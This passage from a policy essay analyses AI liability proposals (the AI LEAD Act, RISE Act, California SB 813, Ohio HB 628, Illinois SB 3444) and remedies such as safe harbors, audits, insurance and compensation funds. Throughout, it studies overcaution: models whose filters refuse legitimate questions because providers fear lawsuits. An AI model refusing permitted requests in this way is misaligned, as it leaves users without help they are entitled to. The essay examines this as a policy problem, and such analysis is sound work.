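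In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of AI-generated libel or discrimination therefore depend on national rules of proof, which differ between countries. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new proposal.

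### The AI LEAD Act

The main US proposal, the AI LEAD Act, is broader than the EU's directive. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. According to Durbin, letting victims sue would force companies to "develop their products with safety in mind" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives victims four ways to win against a developer:

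- the developer designed the system without reasonable care;
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise or description;
- the system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when used, or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way.

In each case the victim must also prove that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.

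To prove careless design, the neighbour would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. She could nearly always point to a filter that would have blocked the answer her attacker received. The requirement would therefore do little to prevent over-refusal unless the court also considered how many harmless questions the filter would have blocked.

The claim over a defective condition is riskier for providers. It imposes strict liability even if the developer took "all possible care". The drafting doesn't make clear whether victims who bring this claim must also identify a reasonable alternative design. If they don't have to, a court could treat the harmful answer itself as proof that the system was unreasonably dangerous.

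Under the claim over promises, a provider that states publicly what its model will refuse could become liable whenever the model fails to refuse it. Its lawyers might then advise it to publish less about safety, which would make the model harder for outsiders to judge.

The bill covers physical harm, financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. These broad terms could cover accurate criticism, a blunt answer about someone's health, or political persuasion. One of the bill's findings is that it sets standards "without implicating expressive speech", but that finding contains no exception for lawful speech. The First Amendment would still protect defendants, though they might have to pay for a long lawsuit to establish that.

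Responsibility along the supply chain depends on what each party did. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. The definition of a deployer includes people who use AI for their own purposes, so the neighbour could sue her attacker under the same provision. A court must dismiss any other deployer if the developer is in the case and can pay.

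If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. This protects victims, but it could leave a small American company responsible for a foreign developer's model that it cannot fully inspect. Small companies would have a reason to choose models from large, solvent American providers, even if an open-weight model suited them better.

The rule on modifications also fits open-weight models badly. A change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it, and developers know that people retrain open models to remove refusals. A victim could argue that this retraining was foreseeable and that the original developer is still responsible. The bill excuses the developer from strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, which would be hard to prove when the model already had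 the dangerous knowledge.

The provision on shared fault is also confusing, because it makes companies "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm each caused, while joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole. In the earlier example, that is the difference between owing $100,000 and owing $1 million.

The bill's operative rules for developers, deployers and lawsuits do not limit damages, and they bar developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Covering earlier harms could compensate existing victims, but it cannot improve decisions that companies have already made.

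Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set American AI back. This prediction is untested because nobody has applied the bill's combination of claims to AI companies. The bill would let states keep stronger rules, so providers would not have a single national standard.

The bill has made little progress. As of August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as only introduced. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March, but PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists no roll call votes. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Its ideas may outlast it, since a Senate discussion draft from March 2026 contains very similar rules on defective design, modification and shared liability, as Barnes & Thornburg explain in *Proposed Senate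 Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

### Rules and their expected effects

The table shows whether each effect is supported by evidence or by theory. Most of the evidence comes from platforms. Some comes from AI companies, but other pressures may also explain what those companies did.

| Rule | Effect on legitimate use | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for intent | Theory: few extra refusals by general-purpose models | Theory: providers can ignore misuse they know about |
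| Liability after a complaint | Evidence: many hosts removed lawful material after false complaints | Evidence: removal can come after copies have spread. Theory: little effect on misuse that nobody reports |
| Criminal liability for vaguely defined help | Evidence: Craigslist closed its personals after the Senate passed FOSTA | Evidence: inconclusive on whether trafficking fell |
| Negligence | Theory: few extra refusals if courts are accurate and lawsuits are cheap, many if not | Evidence: OpenAI and Character.AI added protections after lawsuits |
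| Strict liability for one defined harm, with heavy penalties | Evidence: xAI restricted image editing in Minnesota, but the lawful share of what it blocked is unknown | Evidence: xAI disabled nudification there, while other sites still offered it |
| Strict liability for all misuse | Theory: widespread refusal of useful answers | Theory: strong prevention, unless the company cannot pay |
| Strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic misuse | Theory: more refusals in biology and cybersecurity | Theory: stronger prevention of the worst harms |
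| Strict liability for developers of open weights | Theory: fewer models that people can run themselves | Theory: fewer dangerous releases, but no effect on existing copies |
| Damages in proportion to the added risk | Theory: fewer refusals of easily available facts | Theory: some incentive to prevent harm even when causation is uncertain |

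## Safe harbors, procedures and remedies that limit over-blocking

Lawmakers can also influence how often models refuse requests without changing how much fault a victim must prove. They can protect providers from liability if they take specified precautions, make weak lawsuits cheaper to defend, or make needless refusals more costly.

The earlier filter example shows how a safe harbor could reduce over-blocking. A provider that had to pay $10,000 for each harm chose the strict filter, because it would earn $7,000 with that filter and lose $100 with the lenient one. Suppose a statute protected any provider from liability if it used at least the lenient filter. The provider would then earn $9,900 with the lenient filter, so it would switch to that filter and answer 290,000 more requests. It would still have a strong reason to filter, since without a filter it would owe $100,000 for ten harms.

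The result depends on which filter the statute names. If it named the strict one, the provider would use that filter and refuse as much as before. If it named the lenient one, the person injured by the one dangerous answer that gets past it would receive nothing from the provider.

### The "reasonable steps" proposal

In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), the law professor Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution proposed that a service keep its Section 230 protection for users' content only if it took reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses. They wanted the law to stop protecting sites that profited from abuse, such as those that published intimate images without consent. A service that failed the test would not automatically be liable, because the victim would still have to prove a claim such as defamation.

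Congress has not adopted the proposal. Its main attraction is flexibility, since a judge could expect more of Facebook than of a hobbyist's forum. But a judge can often apply the current Section 230 after reading only the plaintiff's complaint, while a judge deciding what was reasonable usually needs evidence about staff, filters and past complaints. A forum that had acted reasonably might therefore have to pay for much of a lawsuit to prove it.

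The test would also need to change to suit AI. A court that looked only at steps against unlawful use could treat every stricter filter as more reasonable than the last. The statute should require judges to consider the legitimate requests that a precaution would block. The new AI immunity that Jess Miers calls for would raise the same issue if it depended on reasonable safeguards.

### Protection in return for documents or certification

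The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, replaces the open-ended test with a list of documents. A developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which includes the system prompt and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer would also have to warn professionals about known failures. In return, it would not be liable for damages for errors that occurred while a licensed professional, such as a doctor, was using the product to serve a client. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in willful misconduct.

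In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis denied that this was blanket immunity, and the bill's scope supports her. The bill would not help OpenAI in the Florida shooting case, because no professional was serving a client. It could make providers less cautious with doctors, but a patient who asked the same question might still get a refusal. The bill's definition of an error includes harmful omissions, so a developer could also be immune when an overcautious answer left out a dangerous drug interaction. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, so, like the AI LEAD Act, it could expire with the current Congress.

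California considered a much broader exchange in SB 813, which originally would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May 2025 the sponsors had reduced this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

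The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, contains neither. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. Companies do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A good audit might therefore persuade a jury, but it creates no presumption that the victim must overcome.

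A companion law creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California would fragment standards still being developed elsewhere.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* offers the kind of protection that California dropped. The state's attorney general would license verifiers for particular risks. If a verified model caused an injury or property damage of the kind the verifier had checked for, the court would presume that the developer was not liable. To overcome that presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence of misconduct listed in the bill, such as recklessness, misleading the verifier or ignoring a correction it had ordered. The list does not include ordinary carelessness, and the victim would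 also have to show that the misconduct caused the injury.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), concerns only "critical harms". These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. A developer would not be liable for them if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before release, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

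| Proposal | What the provider must do | What it gains | Who judges compliance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citron and Wittes | Take reasonable steps against unlawful uses | Section 230 protection for users' content | A court | Not enacted |
| RISE Act | Publish and update documents about the model | Immunity for errors in professional use | A court | In committee |
| California SB 813 | Choose to have an audit | Evidence a court may consider | The auditor, then a court | Signed September 2026 |
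| Ohio HB 628 | Obtain verification and keep to its terms | A presumption against liability for injury and property damage | A licensed verifier, then a court | Introduced |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and report, and follow the protocol | No liability for critical harms short of recklessness | A court | Returned to committee May 2026 |

Other states have moved cautiously. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the group behind SB 813, planned to promote similar bills elsewhere in 2026. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law on verification organizations by August 3. That law, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders a study of whether such a system would work.

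### Checklists, small firms and nervous verifiers

SB 3444 came closest to giving developers immunity. The developer would choose its own danger thresholds and publish a "high-level summary" of them, so it could adopt a weak protocol, follow it and still be protected. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Anat Lior objects that proving intent or recklessness would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for such disasters, calls the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI supported it, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

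The critics have the better argument. The bill would have removed liability for the disasters where it is most justified, but would not have protected a provider worried about a lawsuit over cleaning products. It might have reduced refusals of biology questions, but it would have left the victims of an attack with almost no claim. The state Senate sent it back to committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead passed a law requiring large AI companies to have risk plans and yearly independent audits, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026)).

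More detailed standards can also fail, because a company may keep meeting them after they stop preventing harm. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the Reason Foundation, warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. Ohio's bill would partly address this concern by letting verifiers update their methods after notifying the attorney general, who would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

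Certification favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If an audit cost $500,000, a provider that gave a billion answers a year would pay 0.05 cents per answer. One that gave a million would pay 50 cents, far more than most answers earn. A public subsidy or a simpler audit for small models would reduce the gap.

A verifier also has an incentive to be lenient if developers choose and pay it. California's law allows payment at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. This helps only in part, because a strict verifier can still lose its next contract.

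Ohio's bill would create the opposite pressure. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to prevent, though the verifier might first get a chance to fix the problem. A verifier earns a fee for each certification but could lose its business over one accident. Much like the internet companies Kreimer described, it would be safest if it demanded stricter filters than society needs.

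Neither law requires verifiers to look for needless refusals. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created an advanced standard covering a system's "efficacy" as well as its safety. The final law refers to expertise in assessing risks. A model that refused half of all legitimate medical questions could do well in a risk audit unless the auditor treated those refusals as a risk to patients.

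### Protecting safety work

Section 230(c)(2) and Article 7 of the DSA are both meant to avoid punishing companies for looking for abuse. An AI statute could provide that testing a model, filtering its answers or reviewing flagged conversations does not by itself prove that the provider knew about a particular user's plan. It could also provide that correcting or filtering a user's text does not by itself make the provider its author.

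American evidence law already gives providers some protection when they improve safety after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use such an improvement, such as a filter added after a shooting, to prove negligence or a product defect. The rule does not cover records of tests run before the injury, which worry providers most.

Medicine has a broader rule. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain analyses of medical errors out of court if a hospital prepares them for a registered safety organization. It does not protect the patient's ordinary medical records, so a victim can still prove what happened. A similar rule for AI could protect a test report that a provider shared with an outside safety body while keeping the user's conversation available to the court.

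Such protection should not cover providers that ignore what the tests find. If a test showed that a model gave usable instructions for a nerve agent and managers released the model anyway, the report would be the best evidence of recklessness, and hiding it would protect the worst conduct. The statute could protect the report on the condition that the provider acts on serious findings within a set time.

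Under the RISE Act, a developer would have 30 days to update its documents after it "discovers a new and material failure mode", and could lose its immunity if missing the deadline caused harm. Because the 30 days would run from discovery, a developer could avoid the deadline by not looking for failures. A duty to test at regular intervals would remove that advantage.

Protecting platforms from liability for removing content can do little on its own to limit over-blocking. After FOSTA, for example, Craigslist could still delete ads without liability, but that did not reduce the legal risk of keeping them.

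### The cost of winning

Even a provider that expects to win may refuse to answer if winning is expensive. In the cleaning-product example, a $3,000 defence was enough to make the provider refuse. If a judge dismissed the case after $1,000 of legal work, the expected cost would fall to half a cent per answer, less than the provider earned, so it would answer. The largest savings usually come from ending a case before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses.

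In August 2026, a federal appeals court made some of those savings less certain. States, school districts and individuals had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and of failing to protect children. A trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but allowed others to proceed. Meta appealed immediately instead of waiting for the trial to end.

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal filed while the case was still under way. Parties can normally appeal only once a case is over, except to enforce some protections that a trial would destroy, such as a government official's immunity from being sued. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 does not qualify because it gives a company a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce after a trial.

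Meta relied on Section 230's statement that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen read this as settling which law prevails, and pointed out that Congress uses explicit words when it wants to spare defendants a trial. A federal appeals court in Denver had reached the same conclusion in 2016. The trial judge had also left the Section 230 question open, which was another reason not to hear the appeal.

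Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that Section 230's main benefit is early dismissal. He quotes the court's warning in *Roommates.com* that websites could "face death by ten thousand duck-bites" if they had to fight every clever claim. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope makes a similar argument in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026). Meta can afford years of litigation, but a small service may delete lawful posts to avoid it.

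The ruling is narrower than this criticism suggests. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, as the judge in this case did with some of the claims, and they can allow an early appeal when the law is unclear. The extra cost arises when a judge wrongly rejects a good defence. If that happened in one case in five, and each mistake cost the provider another $10,000, the average cost of a case that should have been dismissed for $1,000 would rise to $3,000. In the cleaning-product example, that would make the provider refuse again.

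The plaintiffs also have a strong argument. A victim rarely knows before discovery what a company's tests found or which warnings its staff read. EPIC, a privacy group, explains that letting companies appeal each ruling separately could make cases longer and more expensive. That would hurt an injured family more than Meta. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that about 2,400 federal suits could proceed after the decision. In related state cases, Meta had already lost a $375 million verdict in New Mexico, and a Los Angeles jury had awarded a woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube. At least some of these claims could persuade a jury, and a rule that ended all of them early would have ended those too.

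Section 230 may not cover chatbots, so the decision matters to AI providers mainly as a guide to drafting legislation. The RISE Act would make developers "immune from civil liability", SB 3444 provides that they "shall not be held liable", and Ohio's bill creates a presumption. None of them guarantees that a developer will avoid a trial. Under Nguyen's reasoning, if a federal judge misapplied the protection, the developer would probably have to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

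The type of safe-harbor condition also affects litigation costs. A developer can prove in an afternoon that a licensed body had verified its model on the day of the injury, but proving that it took reasonable steps could take months. Conditions that are easy to prove are also the most likely to turn into checklists. A judge could limit costs by allowing discovery only about the safe harbor at first, and extending it to the rest of the case if the developer failed to meet the condition.

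Like some other states, California has an anti-SLAPP law, which lets a defendant sued over speech on a public issue ask the court to dismiss a weak claim early. If the request succeeds, the plaintiff usually pays the defendant's legal fees. Similar fee rules for AI suits would lower the cost of defending against them. They would also deter some injured people with honest but uncertain claims, so courts should be able to excuse those plaintiffs from paying.

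### Making needless refusals cost something

All these measures reduce the cost of answering, but lawmakers could also raise the cost of refusing. In the threshold example, charging a fully liable provider 9 cents for each needless refusal would have much the same effect as a subsidy of 9 cents per answer.

Collecting those payments would be difficult. If only one wrongly refused user in a hundred complained, the payment would have to be $9 to have the same effect, and people would soon send requests hoping to be refused. A refundable deposit, like the one in Fiala and Husovec's experiment, could discourage baseless claims, but nobody has tried this with AI refusals.

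Giving users reasons is easier. A user who gets a vague answer to a biology question may not realize that anything is missing, but one who is told that a filter blocked the question can rephrase it, try another model or complain. The DSA's duty to give reasons probably does not cover a chatbot's refusal to write something, but a new rule could require providers to disclose when a filter has blocked a request or switched it to another model.

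Appeals can help a researcher who has lost an account or been refused vetted access, but not someone who needs advice tonight and cannot wait a week for a review. Few users of European platforms take a dispute to an independent body, although those who do often win. An AI provider could learn more from a small number of appeals by using each successful one to correct the filter for everyone.

Published refusal rates do not depend on user complaints. Platforms have long reported how much content they remove, but those totals do not show how often the removals were mistaken. AI companies already publish some over-refusal rates, but a useful rule would require tests of the finished product, including its filters, with separate results for subjects such as drugs and sexual health. Outside reviewers would decide which requests were legitimate and count answers that left out the important part.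 The RISE Act would help reviewers by making developers publish the system prompts and rating instructions that shape refusals.

An audit for unequal impact would repeat requests, changing only one detail about the user. Outsiders have found bias in a similar way before. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it.

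Auditors need large samples to compare groups when refusals are rare. They would need about 4,700 requests from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 0.5 and 1 percent. That is more than ten times the number *HealMed* used for each language. Auditors should also check how the provider responds to a difference, because the provider could close the gap by refusing everybody more often.

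A regulator can use such figures better than a jury can. A jury sees one injured person and the answer that contributed to the injury, but not the thousands of users whom a stricter filter would have turned away. A regulator can look at both harmful answers and needless refusals, and fine a provider only for a pattern of failure. Germany's NetzDG worked this way, but its effect on lawful posts is still unclear. The US Take It Down Act also relies on a regulator, but it is too new to judge.

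Regulators have weaknesses that private lawsuits do not. They may lack staff or ignore a harm that embarrasses the government. They can also demand, for political reasons, that models refuse more requests, and a company that needs the regulator's goodwill is unlikely to resist. A fine paid to the state also doesn't compensate the victim unless the law directs the money to her.

### Insurance and compensation funds

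Insurance replaces an unpredictable loss with a premium fixed for the year, so a provider has less reason to fear that one answer will ruin it. But insurers raise premiums after large claims, and they can make strict filters a condition of cover. Because an insurer pays for harm and gains nothing from useful answers, it may want more refusals than the provider does.

A compensation fund can pay victims without affecting the provider's decision about each answer. In the filter example, the lenient setting let through one harm that cost the victim $10,000. The answers were worth $99,000, enough to compensate her in full. But the provider earned only $9,900, so users or taxpayers would have to contribute. A fixed annual charge would work better than a charge per answer, because about 1 cent per answer would take everything the provider earned from answering.

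The United States created such a fund for vaccines, another product whose benefits go largely to people other than the seller. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market and threatened the supply. Congress responded in 1986 with a programme that pays for certain injuries without proof of negligence. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents funds the programme. It has paid more than $5 billion, and manufacturers have kept supplying vaccines.

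AI misuse is harder to insure against in this way. Doctors can list a vaccine's known side effects and estimate how often they occur, while a fund for AI victims would have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a particular crime. A simpler approach would be for AI providers to contribute to the state programmes that already compensate victims of violent crime. These programmes pay whether or not the attacker used a chatbot, but they usually cap payments far below the cost of a serious injury.

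A court can also create a fund after a company loses a case. According to Stanciuc, a New Mexico judge ordered a $567 million youth mental health fund in the state's case against Meta on August 7, 2026. Such a fund can pay for treatment for children who would never have sued, but only after years of litigation.

Nuclear power offers a closer model for catastrophes. Each US reactor operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators share the additional cost up to a legal limit. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI companies a reason to watch each other's safety, though a pool of that size would cover less than 2 percent of the trillion-dollar catastrophe in the earlier example.

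A fund does not by itself prevent harm. If a provider pays the same charge however careless it is, it has no financial reason to run even the lenient filter. Lawmakers would have to make protection from lawsuits depend on a tested level of care, or charge more to providers whose models repeatedly contributed to injuries. But if those charges rose steeply after a single injury, providers would again have an incentive to refuse.
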